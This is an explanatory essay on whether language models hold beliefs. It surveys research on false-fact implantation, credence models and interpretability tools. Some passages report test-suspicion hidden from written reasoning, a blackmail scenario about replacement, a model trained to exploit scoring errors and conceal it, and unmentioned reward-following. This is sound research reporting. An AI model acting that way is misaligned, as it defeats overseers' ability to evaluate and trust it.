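In the robustness tests, fine-tuned models stuck to the false claim more than prompted ones did. In one test, Slocum and colleagues told each model that someone had just trained it on something false, and that it should answer from common sense and first principles. The prompted model then correctly reported that Kansas voters had rejected the amendment, but the fine-tuned model still reported that it had passed by 52% to 48%. In another test, Claude argued against the claim for four turns. Prompted models often gave in, while fine-tuned ones usually kept defending the claim and sometimes tried to persuade Claude of it, citing details from the invented documents.

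Longer reasoning made little difference. Slocum and colleagues implanted six claims in Qwen3-32B, a model trained to reason at length before answering, and let it reason for up to about 1,200 tokens. The model changed its position during its reasoning in at most 10% of cases. On the cake question, its reasoning included the common advice of 350°F but ended on 450°F. Slocum and colleagues suggest that training may not have rewarded models for questioning what they firmly believe.

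A rational believer changes her mind when the evidence turns against her, so refusing to give in is not always a sign of belief. Slocum and colleagues also gave the fine-tuned models a simulated web search that returned a detailed account of the truth, and the models often abandoned the false claim. For most kinds of claim, an unmodified model abandoned the truth about as readily when the search returned the false account, so by this measure the implanted claims were held about as firmly as the knowledge they replaced.

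### What the probes found

For the third test, Slocum and colleagues trained truth probes on unrelated true and false statements. They counted a claim as implanted only if the probe classified it as true and the fact it replaced as false. Claims usually met this standard in the fine-tuned models, except for the most egregious ones. Claims also usually met it in the prompted models, which stopped asserting them when challenged.

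One explanation is that a prompt only temporarily changes what the model takes to be true. It changes the activations, where Chalmers locates occurrent attitudes, but not the weights. Another is that the probe detects what is true according to the prompt, whether or not the model accepts it. Either way, a good score on an ordinary truth probe is weak evidence of a lasting belief.

Slocum and colleagues ran a harder test, using probes trained on implanted claims. They implanted 20 false claims and 20 true ones in a smaller Llama model, trained probes to separate true from false on every topic but one, and tested them on the remaining topic. The probes detected most of the implanted falsehoods but failed on all five claims about events after the training data ended and on three of the five about earlier events. By this test, the model represented those eight claims like things it had learned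 in the ordinary way.

A detectable difference does not prove disbelief. The invented documents used words like "surprising" far more often than ordinary web pages, and the probes seem to have relied on this. But when Slocum and colleagues broke one probe down into features, they found it also relied on a feature for hypothetical scenarios, such as a snail crawling around the moon. This is a bigger problem for the claim that the model believes what it learned, because imagining a scenario is different from believing it is real.

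### The claims that would not take

Egregious claims did worst on all three kinds of test. The model with the false law of gravity used that law to solve physics problems, but when Slocum and colleagues asked it to criticise a text stating the law, it identified the law as false. An interpretationist can't say without qualification that this model believes the law, because the belief predicts how the model solves the problems but not how it criticises the text.

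Slocum and colleagues could partly predict which false claims would be implanted successfully. Before fine-tuning, they compared the probabilities the model assigned to the false answer and the true one. This comparison explained about 60% of the variation in success between claims on most measures. Plausible claims were usually implanted after 2,000 to 10,000 documents, while implantation of egregious claims kept improving with more.

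This pattern makes sense if a model's beliefs depend on one another. If one vote in Kansas had gone differently, little else the model has learned would have to change. An inverse-cube law of gravity conflicts with much of what it has learned about orbits and tides, and any of that knowledge may lead it back to the inverse-square law.

### False facts in the prompt

Fine-tuning a new model for every claim takes much longer than writing a prompt, so Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, tried to train one model to believe claims placed in its prompt. They put a false claim in a labelled slot at the start of the prompt, followed by a document written as if the claim were true. They trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to predict the document but not the slot. They hoped that after many such claims the model would treat whatever appeared in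 the slot as something it already knew. They also included some true claims, so that the model wouldn't learn to treat the slot as a sign of falsehood, and ordinary questions with an irrelevant claim or none.

The test used claims the model had never seen. An answer counted as belief only if the model acted on the claim and never mentioned the slot, even in its private reasoning. On simple questions, the original model met this standard 9% of the time. The rate rose to 65% after training on 100 claims and to 86% after 10,000.

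The low starting figure understates what plain prompting achieves. In a separate test on 80 claims, the original model followed the claim in 30% of its answers but avoided citing the prompt in only 8%. A person who says "According to the paper, the bridge is closed" may well believe it, so citing a source doesn't rule out belief. Part of the gain therefore comes from the model learning to present the claims as its own knowledge.

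The trained model held its claims less firmly under pressure. Sutradhar and Roger asked it about a claim, then asked whether it was sure, and finally told it that authoritative references said the opposite. It stuck to the claim throughout in 47% of conversations, compared with 0.6% for the original model. The figure rose to 55% after they added reinforcement learning that rewarded the model for acting on a claim without naming the slot. Models fine-tuned on a single claim resisted this pressure better. The reward makes the behaviour harder to interpret, because the model could learn to stop mentioning the slot without believing the claims any more than before.

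To get evidence that did not depend on what the model wrote, they used a *Jacobian lens*, which translates activations in the middle of the network into the words they make more likely. They counted words like "false" or "mistaken" among the top ten. The original model averaged 0.53 such words just after a false claim in the slot and 0.007 after a true one. The trained model averaged 0.013 after a false claim and 0.010 after a true one.

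This result supports a representationalist view, but it may reflect the slot more than the claims. In the trained models, the lens found about 0.3 such words when Sutradhar and Roger put false statements in the prompt without the slot, and almost none when they put the same statements inside the slot. The training may have taught the models not to react to falsehoods in that position. Before reinforcement learning, the lens also didn't indicate which claims the model would stick to under pressure.

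The results were less encouraging for a larger model, Qwen3.6-27B. After the same kind of training, it followed about 90% of the claims, but in at most 20% of cases did it without citing the prompt, so it seems to have learned mainly to follow whatever was put in the slot.

Fine-tuning on a single claim also made models more likely to accept invented things as real. Sutradhar and Roger asked models whether certain things were real, including "orrenite", a mineral they had made up. The original model gave such inventions a probability of 0.8% on average, compared with 34% for the models fine-tuned on one claim and 12% for the model trained with the slot. Part of what looks like belief in a particular claim may therefore be a general tendency to accept unfamiliar things as real.

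### Believing and playing a part

A sceptic might say that a model with an implanted claim is only playing a character who believes it. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) notes that language models readily treat the description of a situation as an instruction to act it out. In one example, a prompt told Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro that it was a secret service agent guarding a facility under the White House. Gemini's answer described its rigid posture and steady voice, as a novelist might. With prompts from the same collection, Gemini almost always dropped the character once a user said it could stop role-playing.

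Smith and colleagues also told Gemini that it was Qwen, a rival model. This identity was much harder to dislodge, but not when they told Gemini to *pretend* to be Qwen. They conclude that telling Gemini it was Qwen probably changed what it believed about itself. If it had only been following its instructions more strictly, the instruction to pretend should have worked at least as well.

Playing a part resembles supposing, which Chalmers lists as an attitude distinct from believing. Someone might suppose that it is raining to work out whether a match would go ahead. She draws the consequences as carefully as a believer would, but she doesn't put on a coat. Tests that only measure whether a model draws consequences therefore can't rule out role-play. Ordinary truth probes can't either, since the prompted models passed them.

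Telling a model to scrutinise its beliefs is a better test. As a control, Slocum and colleagues told an unmodified model to pretend that a claim was true. The model gave the false answer to most direct questions, but when also told to examine its reasoning, it often abandoned that answer, while the fine-tuned models mostly kept theirs.

They also created situations in which acting on the false claim would cause real harm. An actor who says on stage that a mushroom is safe to eat won't serve it to her children. For the subtle errors and the earlier events, the pretending model followed the false claim much less often than the fine-tuned one. This test suits an interpretationist especially well because it sets the supposed belief against one of the model's desires. If the model wants to avoid harm, acting on the claim is evidence that it thinks the claim is true. The inference assumes that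 fine-tuning did not also make the model care less about harm.

Perhaps the best evidence comes from how the models learned. Slocum and colleagues put a warning at the top of every invented document saying that it was false, and the models still adopted the plausible claims. They then trained a model on conversations in which it was instructed to pretend that the claim was true, and the belief disappeared when they removed the instructions. A model can evidently learn a claim as part of a role and drop it when the role ends, but ordinary fine-tuning on documents usually does something else.

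The models picked up the claims even from documents labelled as false. A careful reader would discount such documents, and the models could recognise the labels when asked whether the documents were trustworthy. So they did not acquire the claims by weighing evidence. This makes them poor reasoners, but people also come to believe things merely because they have heard them often.

Smith and colleagues still think the worry about role-play applies to fine-tuned beliefs, because researchers have to check for them in the same ways as for any other belief. They share Dennett's view of belief. On that view, if a model kept up the role in every conversation, whatever the consequences, there would be no reason left to call it a role. A representationalist could disagree if the model still represented the real oven temperature as the true one. The probes that detected most of the implanted falsehoods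 give this objection some support, although they may have been responding only to the surprised tone of the documents.

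## Sixteen questions, one degree of belief: testing whether belief predicts behaviour

Tests of implanted claims mostly treat belief as all or nothing, but it is often more useful to know how sure a model is. A doctor who consults an assistant about a patient will want to know whether it gives kidney disease a 5% or a 50% chance. Researchers often publish such figures as a model's credences. In *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, Keeling and Street (2024) argue that none of the usual ways of measuring credences is known to be reliable, even if models have them.

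### Three measures of confidence

The simplest way to measure a model's degree of belief is to ask it. If it answers that it is 75% sure that David Fincher directed *Fight Club*, perhaps its credence is 0.75. But a model chooses each token at random, with some tokens more likely than others, so on another try it might answer 90%. People's reports of their confidence vary too, so this variation mainly shows that one report is not enough.

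Another way is to ask who directed the film a hundred times and count the answers. If the model names Fincher 95 times, its credence is supposedly about 0.95. The count depends, however, on a setting called the *temperature*, T, which the user chooses. The network gives each possible token k a score xₖ, and this formula turns the scores into probabilities:

pₖ = e^(xₖ/T) / (e^(x₁/T) + e^(x₂/T) + …)

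If "yes" has a score of 2, "no" has a score of 0 and no other token matters, the model will answer "yes" 88% of the time at a temperature of 1, 98% of the time at 0.5 and 73% of the time at 2, even though the network is the same. Keeling and Street suggest using the temperature from training, which is typically 1, and drawing from all the tokens instead of only the few most likely. They still see no established reason why the spread of answers should match the model's credence. For example, a person who is 60% sure that it was Fincher will name him every time rather than 60% of the time.

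Researchers can also use the probability that the network assigns to the token "Yes" instead of the lottery. This is the probability of a word, but a credence is about a proposition, which "sure" and "absolutely" would also affirm. Researchers can add up the probabilities of all the affirmative words and divide by the total for affirmative and negative words. But "probably" and "unsure" fall into neither group, and there is no obvious way to combine a 70% probability of "Yes" with a 12% probability of "probably". Rewording the question also changes the probabilities.

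### One number behind many answers

*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, September 2026) treats each answer as a noisy sign of the model's credence, so it does not have to choose among these measures. It tests whether a single number can account for many different answers at once. The paper does not discuss Keeling and Street's objection, but its method is a good reply to much of it.

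The number is a *latent variable*, z, which means that nobody observes it directly and researchers infer it from the answers. It lies between 0 and 1 and stands for the model's degree of belief that something is the case, such as that a patient has kidney disease. For a decision with two options, the formula is

logit Pr(a = 1) = α + β · logit(z)

Here a = 1 means that the model takes the action, such as recommending a screening test. The *logit* of a probability p is ln(p/(1 − p)), which is 0 when p is 50%, positive above that and negative below. The parameter α reflects how readily the model takes the action in general, and β how sharply its choice depends on z. Each decision has its own α and β, but z is the same for every answer about a given patient.

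In an invented example, a patient has a z of 0.2, and α is 4.4 and β is 2 for the screening decision. The logit of 0.2 is ln(0.25), or about −1.39. The right-hand side is then 4.4 − 2.77 = 1.63, so the model has an 84% probability of recommending screening. The table adds other values of z and a second invented model, whose choices depend much less on z.

| z | Chance of screening if α = 4.4 and β = 2 | Chance of screening if α = 1.1 and β = 0.5 |
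|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 18% | 41% |
| 0.1 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.2 | 84% | 60% |
| 0.5 | 99% | 75% |

Both models become more likely than not to screen when z reaches about 0.1, but only the first comes close to applying a rule. The study assumes that when a prompt asks for a numerical probability, the model's answers scatter around z, which ties z to the ordinary scale of probabilities.

A sufficiently flexible formula could encode all of a model's answers in the digits of one number, which nobody would call a belief. To rule this out, Smolin and Wilder impose two restrictions. *Monotonicity* requires β to be positive, so that a higher z can only make screening more likely. We would expect this of a belief, because a doctor who wants to screen sick people should be more willing to screen a patient the surer she is that he is sick. *Sufficiency* requires z to contain everything that connects the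 answers. Once we know z, learning that the model accepted a bet that the patient is ill should not further help us predict whether it would screen him. We would expect this too, because a belief sums up what someone has concluded about a question, and all her decisions can draw on it.

In his blog post *do llms have beliefs*, Wilder explains why a standard like this is unavoidable. One can make sense of any behaviour by attributing strange enough beliefs and desires, so the attribution is informative only if it is tied to what a rational agent would believe and do.

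Relaxing the restrictions did not noticeably improve Smolin and Wilder's predictions, whether they gave each case two latent numbers instead of one or let the answers depend on z through a more flexible curve. They also checked whether a model's decisions contained information about the truth that z left out. If so, among patients with the same z, those the model chose to screen would be ill more often than those it did not. For highly capable models, this leftover information was small, less than 5% on the study's relative measure.

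### Patients, werewolves and survey experiments

The study covers nine models and three subjects, with 500 cases in each. In the first, a case is the profile of a patient from a US national health survey, and the unknown is whether the patient has chronic kidney disease. The second is Werewolf, a game in which players with hidden roles try to work out who is a werewolf. A case is the transcript of a game between AI models, cut off partway through, and the unknown is whether a particular player is a werewolf. In the third, a case describes two versions of a social science survey experiment, and the unknown is which version produced the higher average result.

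Each model responded to 16 separate prompts for every case. Three are questions about how likely the unknown is, answered respectively with a number, a rating on a five-point scale from "very unlikely" to "very likely", and a choice among five ranges. One calls for a plain decision, such as whether to screen the patient or vote to eliminate the player. The other twelve present four decision problems in three ways each. In the first version of one problem, the instruction is to screen the patient if the probability of disease is at least 20%. In the second, missing a sick patient is described as four times as bad as screening a healthy one. The third is a bet that gains four points if the patient is sick and loses one point if he is not.

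For someone who wants the best expected result, these three versions are the same problem. If p is the probability of disease, the bet is worth taking when 4p is greater than 1 − p, or when p is greater than 20%. The same calculation applies to the costs. The other three problems have thresholds of 5%, 10% and 33.3%.

### Strong models and weak ones

Smolin and Wilder fitted the formula on some cases and tested it on others. For each new case, they inferred z from the three likelihood answers and used it to predict the thirteen decisions, then did the reverse, predicting the likelihood answers from the decisions. The predictions' score was how often they put two cases in the right order, where guessing would score 0.5.

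The most capable models scored between 0.8 and 0.95 in all three subjects, and z explained 60% to 90% of the variation in their answers. Weaker models scored much lower. Their choices depended only loosely on z, like those of the second model in the table, while the most capable models came closer to switching at a definite threshold.

A single stated probability predicted a model's behaviour nearly as well as all its other answers together. For the best models, it achieved more than 90% of the other answers' improvement over guessing. In their first objection, Keeling and Street wanted a reason to think that a model's reported confidence tracks its credence. If a credence is whatever guides a range of decisions, this result is such a reason for the best models. The study also used a temperature of 1 throughout, which Keeling and Street consider the least arbitrary value. Their doubts still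 apply to weak models, whose reported probabilities predict their behaviour much less well.

Every prompt told the model to reason before answering, which may explain part of the agreement. A strong model deciding whether a probability exceeds 20% may well begin by writing down an estimate, and its decisions would then fit its stated probabilities because it had produced a similar estimate each time. A shared degree of belief would still explain why the model arrived at similar estimates in separate conversations.

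To see how far the predictions would transfer, Smolin and Wilder replaced the separate formulas for the twelve parameterised decisions with a single one, which includes the threshold τ that the instructions imply:

logit Pr(a = 1) = α + β · [logit(z) − logit(τ)]

They fitted α and β on two ways of presenting the decisions and predicted the third, then did the same with subjects, and finally with both together. So a formula fitted without any bets or games of Werewolf could predict bets about werewolves. For the most capable models, these predictions ranked the answers almost perfectly and explained roughly 60% to 80% of the variation. For weaker models, the predictions were considerably worse than when the formula had been fitted to each setting. This is the study's best evidence, because we wouldn't expect a formula that only summarised a model's habits with one kind of question to work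 on another.

The strongest model tested, GPT-5.6 Terra, also came closest to switching at the thresholds in its instructions, however the prompt presented the problem. Weaker models often needed a higher z to accept a bet than to take an equivalent action described differently. Even so, z can predict a model's choices when they seem to contradict its degree of belief. Suppose a model gives an event a 60% chance but declines a bet that pays two to one, which is worth taking at any probability above 33%. If it reliably accepts such bets only when z is above 0.7, z still predicts what it does. The model may dislike risk, or it may be bad at putting its degree of belief into numbers. Smolin and Wilder conclude that even less capable models can usefully be described as having degrees of belief, though not necessarily in the form of probabilities. That seems generous for the weakest models, since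 z predicts their answers poorly.

### What a sceptic can accept

Smolin and Wilder grant that someone could accept all their results and still deny that models have beliefs. A distinction from the earlier paper helps to explain why. Many economists treat credences as a way of describing choices. If an agent's choices are consistent enough, one can describe it as maximising its expected payoff given certain probabilities, and those probabilities are by definition its credences. Others think a credence is a real mental state that causes the choices. Keeling and Street argue that researchers who attribute credences to language models usually mean the second, and they find the evidence for it inconclusive. The 16 answers are the kind of evidence the economists ask for, but they don't show whether anything inside the network corresponds to z, which is what someone who holds the second view would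 want to know.

Interpretationists face a similar worry. A hospital computer could apply a fixed formula to a patient's age and blood pressure, display the probability of kidney disease, and recommend screening if that probability is above a threshold the user has entered. It would pass the kidney test perfectly. Like a thermometer, it would not thereby have beliefs, because a description of its formula predicts its output just as well as attributing beliefs to it does. The case for belief is stronger for the language models because the same network passed in three unrelated subjects and nobody has a short formula for its answers. That case therefore depends more on how widely z works than on how accurately it predicts answers in any one subject.

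The tests are still narrow. Each unknown had only two possible values, and each decision stood alone. When people say that a coding assistant believes something about a program, they usually have in mind many connected facts that guide a long series of actions and change as the work goes on. The study also did not test whether a model's credences fit together. If a game has two werewolves and a player is not one of them, her credences that each of the other players is a werewolf should add up to two, but the study asked about only one player in each case. The models also had to answer at once, so a z of 0.5 shows that a model was undecided but not whether it would have looked for more evidence.

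### The network, the conversation or the character

Each prompt started a new conversation, so z describes something that separate conversations had in common. This might suggest that the believer is the trained model, though conversations with the same model can diverge. Smolin and Wilder ran a further experiment to find out how much this divergence matters.

They asked a model to reason about a case five times, without requiring a numerical answer. They then continued the conversation from each piece of reasoning in five separate branches, asking for a probability in each. They repeated this for 30 cases in each subject with two models, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2. Typically, about half of the variation in a model's probabilities for the same case depended on which piece of reasoning preceded them. They then took a larger set of such pieces and gave the model all 16 prompts after each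 one. Answers given after one piece of reasoning usually predicted answers given after another fairly well, but they predicted other answers given after the same piece better, sometimes much better.

So if we attribute beliefs wherever they predict behaviour best, the answer may depend on the belief. A model will rely on Paris being the capital of France in nearly every conversation, but it may believe that Jamie is probably a werewolf only in conversations where it has reasoned its way to that conclusion.

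Most philosophers who have written on the question favour the conversation. The interpretationists Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman argue in *What Does ChatGPT Want?* (2025) that no set of beliefs and desires predicts everything a trained model does across all its conversations. They attribute these states to *instances*, each of which is the model as it runs in one conversation. On their account, every instance tends to want to be helpful, honest and harmless, and may also have goals from its prompt. Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, also rejects the trained model. He rejects the hardware too, because one conversation may move between data centres and one chip may process many conversations at once. He thinks we talk to a *thread*, which lasts as long as the conversation does, even if the company switches models halfway through.

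Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, object to that last step. As a model processes a conversation, it stores activations for every earlier token and draws on them for each new one. They cite an experiment in which Claude had to write a line that rhymed with "grab it". A feature for "rabbit" became active before Claude had written any of the line, and then shaped the words leading up to the rhyme. If another model took over in the middle of the line, it would get the text but not the plan, and might finish with "habit". If the same model continued on another server, it would reread the text and reconstruct nearly the same activations. They conclude that changing the model replaces one mind with another.

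This argument appeals mainly to representationalists. An interpretationist could test it by giving DeepSeek the reasoning Gemma wrote about a case. If DeepSeek's answers then fitted Gemma's earlier answers as well as Gemma's own later ones did, there would be little reason to say that the believer had changed.

Another possibility is that beliefs belong to a *persona*, a stable character that a model can adopt. Training a model to write insecure code can make it give malicious answers on unrelated subjects, as though it had become a different character, and long conversations can cause similar changes. Beckmann and Butlin describe a conversation in which the model Qwen 3 32B had come to talk as if it were conscious. Asked ten times who it was, it called itself a "ghost in the machine" every time. After they edited the activations stored from its earlier turns, without changing the text, it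 called itself a language model every time.

Some of the findings they review suggest that changing a model's persona can change what it believes. In one study, the direction in a model's activations that separates true from false claims depended on the persona. In another, however, the claims that models represented as true mostly stayed the same when they convincingly played historical figures. A model might therefore play Charles Darwin without believing what Darwin believed, while a deeper change of persona could alter its beliefs.

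Beckmann and Butlin leave open three candidates for the mind: the instance, the stretch of one conversation in which a single persona is active, and the persona itself wherever the model adopts it. On the third view, one mind can be present in thousands of conversations. If one user tells it that an event has happened since its training and another tells it that the event hasn't, it may believe both. They compare this to a person who believes different things at different times. But a person who changes her mind gives up the earlier belief, whereas the persona would hold both beliefs at once, and neither conversation could correct the other. To predict what the persona will say about the event, we need to know which conversation it is in, so for this belief at least, the conversation seems the better candidate.

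Jonathan Birch denies that anything in a conversation lasts long enough to hold a belief throughout. Each reply is a separate piece of processing, perhaps in a different city, and he thinks only the written record connects them. Keeling and Street (2026), in *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*, reply that a character arises from the exchange between the user and the model, as each anticipates what the other will do, so it can survive a change of hardware or even of model. They think it plausible that such characters have beliefs, because we could not predict the conversation efficiently without attributing beliefs to them. This is compatible with their earlier doubts about how to measure a model's credences.

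The branching experiment cannot show whether a belief belongs to a conversation or a persona, because it varied the reasoning but not the character. Researchers could test this with the same method by inferring z while a model was in one persona and using it to predict the model's decisions in another. If the predictions failed whenever the persona changed, even within a single conversation, that would be evidence that the persona holds the belief.

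## Suspecting a test without saying so: reading unspoken thoughts as text

Smolin and Wilder could estimate how strongly a model believed that a patient had kidney disease because they chose that question in advance. The probes for Othello boards and for true statements also look only for propositions that researchers have already picked. These methods will miss any thought the researchers did not expect, such as the thought that the patient is invented and the case is a test.

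Chalmers proposes a more ambitious goal, which he calls *thought logging*. A thought logger would use facts about an AI system's computations to produce a running list of its propositional attitudes. In his example, the log of a chess program starts with the goal of winning. It then records a credence of 0.8 that moving the queen to f8 will win, the goal of making that move, and the move itself.

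Chalmers borrows a format for the log's entries from David Lewis, who asked in 1974 how to work out the beliefs and desires of a man called Karl from the physical facts about him. An entry gives the attitude (believing or desiring), its degree, the time, and a sentence expressing its content. Lewis hoped to analyse all other attitudes in terms of these two. If wondering is a desire to know, his format can record it as "Karl desires, to some degree, that he come to know whether his train has left." If wondering is a separate attitude to a question, the log needs another verb that takes a question instead of a statement. Chalmers is open to adding other attitudes.

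No log could list every belief, because anyone who believes that it is raining arguably also believes that it is raining or Tuesday, and so on without end. Chalmers would therefore restrict the log to active attitudes or to the most significant ones. He notes that a model's written reasoning often misdescribes why the model answered as it did, and probably leaves a lot out, though it may look like such a log because it consists of sentences and sometimes mentions goals and probabilities. In 2026 Anthropic published two methods for reading what a model does not write.

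### From numbers to English and back

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) introduced the *natural language autoencoder* in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. Like a sparse autoencoder, it compresses an activation and then tries to rebuild it, but the compressed version is English text.

The autoencoder has two parts, both made from copies of the model under study. The *verbaliser* receives a prompt with an activation inserted in place of a word, and writes a few short paragraphs, called an explanation. The *reconstructor* reads only the explanation and tries to produce the original activation. If h is the activation and ĥ is the reconstruction, training makes this quantity as small as possible:

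L = average of ‖h − ĥ‖²

L is the average squared distance between the original list of numbers and the rebuilt one. The verbaliser gets a higher reward for explanations that lead to a smaller L, and the reconstructor learns from its errors in the ordinary way.

To judge whether L is small, one can compare it with V, the error from always guessing the average activation:

share of variance explained = 1 − L/V

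If V were 0.5 and L were 0.15, the share would be 1 − 0.15/0.5 = 0.7. The autoencoders in the study reached 0.6 to 0.8, so a few hundred words of English captured most of the variation between activations.

L does not require an explanation to be true or even readable. To get readable text, the researchers first trained both parts on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5. They gave Claude passages that broke off partway and asked what a language model must be "thinking about" at that point. They encouraged it to use words like "often" and "typically" where the model would be uncertain. Without this first stage, some runs degenerated into garbled text even as their scores rose.

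They also checked whether the explanations contained a private code that only the reconstructor could read. Paraphrasing the explanations, shuffling their points or translating them into French lowered the scores only slightly, so the reconstructor seems to rely mostly on the words' ordinary meaning.

### Editing an explanation to change what the model does

The earlier "grab it" rhyme experiment suggested that Claude chose "rabbit" before writing the line that ended with it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues repeated it with Claude Opus 4.6. At the end of the first line, the explanation of the model's activation mentioned a rabbit several times. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" in the explanation, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the two results to the model's activation. The couplet then ended with "a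 ferocious mouse" instead of "a starving rabbit".

This worked about half the time. Some of the new lines were muddled, such as one that ended "a mouse in a house of a cat". The edit might also have made the word "mouse" more likely without changing any plan.

Another of their experiments avoids that problem. They asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but its instructions contained a formula that rewarded even ones. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers then changed "reward" to "penalty" in the explanations of its activation at the end of the formula, and again added the difference. The model gave odd numbers more often than when they added a random direction. Since they only swapped "reward" for "penalty", the edit can't have worked just by making the inserted word more likely. They take this as evidence that the explanation captured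 the model's "latent belief" about its situation.

"Belief" is a reasonable word for a state that has content and affects a choice. But the edit may instead have made even numbers less attractive, which would be a change in desire rather than belief. Small changes to the prompt also altered the behaviour, and it does not seem to occur in the version Anthropic offers to outside programmers.

### Signs that a model suspects a test

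Developers often test how a model behaves when it has the chance to do harm. In one of Anthropic's tests, the model learns that an engineer, Kyle, is going to replace it and is having an affair, and the researchers see whether it blackmails him. A model that recognises the test might behave better because of it. In one transcript, Opus 4.6 decided against blackmail and wrote nothing about a test, but the explanations of its activations included the sentence "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me."

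To find out how common this is, the researchers took transcripts from 16 sets of tests and from ordinary use. They picked 50 random tokens from the model's side of each transcript and had another model grade the 50 explanations. A transcript counted as suspicious if even one explanation treated the conversation as a test. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) gives these rates:

| Transcripts | Share that counted as suspicious |
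|---|---|
| A test of whether the model does damage while coding, such as deleting important files | 16% |
| SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of programming problems | 26% |
| Ordinary conversations on claude.ai | Under 1% |

In the destructive-coding test, the model never put the suspicion into words.

These percentages are the share of transcripts in which at least one of 50 explanations mentions a test, not how strongly the model believed it was being tested. If each explanation independently had a 0.6% chance of mentioning a test, about 26% of transcripts would count, since 1 − 0.994⁵⁰ ≈ 0.26. The method can also miss a suspicion. In the blackmail test, Opus 4.6 stated its suspicion in writing more often than the explanations indicated it. Fifty tokens are a small part of a long response, but even the explanations for tokens right beside a written suspicion did not mention it.

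Nobody can look up what the model believes, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed things that should make it more or less suspicious and checked whether the share of transcripts counted as suspicious changed as expected. They first compared tests with real use. Only two of 50 transcripts from Anthropic's own use of its coding assistant counted as suspicious, and both were conversations about designing tests.

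They also steered the model with a direction obtained by comparing two similar prompts, only one of which stated that the model was in a test. In all six tests they tried, adding this direction raised the rate and subtracting it lowered the rate. Finally, they had Claude rewrite the prompts of 11 tests to be more realistic. For example, a multiple-choice chemistry problem became a message from someone who had just made a compound in the lab and wanted to identify it. The rate fell or stayed the same in every test, though several of the differences were small enough to be due to chance.

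These checks make it likely that the explanations respond to something about testing in the activations, but they don't show that the model believes it is in a test. In the two coding transcripts, for example, a model that is helping to design a test has tests in mind without suspecting that it is in one. Adding a direction for "this is a test" would make explanations mention tests whether the model believed it or was only thinking about it. On SWE-bench, some explanations counted because they named the benchmark. But a model could recognise a benchmark problem without believing it is being tested, just as a teacher can recognise an old exam question in a student's email without thinking that she is sitting the exam.

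The researchers call what they measured "evaluation awareness". "Aware", like "know", applies only to what is true, so a model that suspected a test during a real conversation would be mistaken, not aware of one. "Suspicion" applies whether or not the model is right.

### Invented details

Explanations often contain false statements about the text the model has read. One explanation of the rabbit couplet quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which was not in the prompt. Another explanation named a chronicle that was never mentioned in the passage, which was about Korean historical records. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that explanations were right about the general subject more often than about details, and that claims were more likely to be true if they recurred at several neighbouring tokens. The rate of false claims hardly changed during training.

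A wrong detail may still help the reconstructor, because naming the wrong Korean chronicle narrows down the subject better than naming none. An independent researcher later trained an autoencoder for the open model Qwen 3.6-27B with an extra reward for names and numbers that occurred in the text. The share of its names and numbers that appeared in the text rose from about 12% to 42%, and reconstruction did not get worse.

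That reward compares an explanation with the text the model read. The text doesn't show whether the scenario felt constructed to the model, so researchers need independent evidence to check claims about that.

An early version of Opus 4.6 occasionally answered English prompts in Russian. The explanations referred to Russian long before the reply began, and suggested that the model took the user to be a native Russian speaker. This led the researchers to look for and find a real cause in the training data, where somebody had translated some prompts into English but left the replies in the original language. But these examples don't confirm that the model had a belief about the user, since it might only have learned to associate certain English prompts with Russian replies.

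Researchers can also test the method on a model whose hidden motive they already know. In one test, they used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that colleagues had trained to exploit supposed errors in the systems that score its answers, and to hide that it was doing so. For example, it put chocolate in recipes because it had learned that the scoring systems rewarded this. Anthropic reports that an automated investigator without access to the training data uncovered the hidden motive in only 12% to 15% of attempts with a natural language autoencoder, and in less than 3% without one.

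### Words that a model is ready to say

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced the *Jacobian lens* two months later. It is the tool that Sutradhar and Roger used to look for words like "false" after a false claim in a prompt. The lens estimates which words the model would become more likely to write, immediately or later on, if one strengthened an activation slightly. For each layer ℓ, Gurnee and colleagues computed

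J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t

Here h_ℓ,t is the activation at layer ℓ and position t in the text, and h_final,t′ is the activation in the last layer at position t′, which is either t or a later position. The fraction is the rate at which the second activation changes when the first changes slightly. Both activations are lists of numbers, so J_ℓ is a table with a rate for every pair of numbers, one from each list. If raising a number in the first list by 0.01 raises a number in the second by 0.02, the entry for that pair is 2. Averaging over many positions in 1,000 texts removes what is peculiar to one text and leaves the model's general tendency to put something into words.

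To read an activation h, one computes

lens(h) = softmax(W · norm(J_ℓ h))

Multiplying h by J_ℓ estimates its effect on the last layer, and "norm" rescales the result. W is the model's own table for turning its last activation into a score for each word, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The output is a ranked list of words. In roughly the first third of the network, the lists are mostly noise, and in the last few layers they give the next word. In the layers between, they often contain words that appear in neither the prompt nor the answer.

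For example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with "8", and the lens shows "spider" in the middle layers. When the researchers replaced the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer changed to "6". Such swaps on 50 questions that required an unstated middle step changed the answer as they should in 54% of cases for Claude Haiku 4.5 and in 70% for Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

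Swapping the middle step took effect earlier in the network than swapping the answer directly, by about 17% of the network's depth. This suggests that the model first identified the animal and then used it to find the answer. If the "spider" pattern had already contained some of the answer "8", both swaps should have taken effect at the same depth.

The model can use the same pattern in several ways. When the researchers replaced the pattern for "France" with the one for "China", the model gave China's capital, language and continent in reply to three different prompts. These patterns are therefore available for inference, as a representationalist expects beliefs to be.

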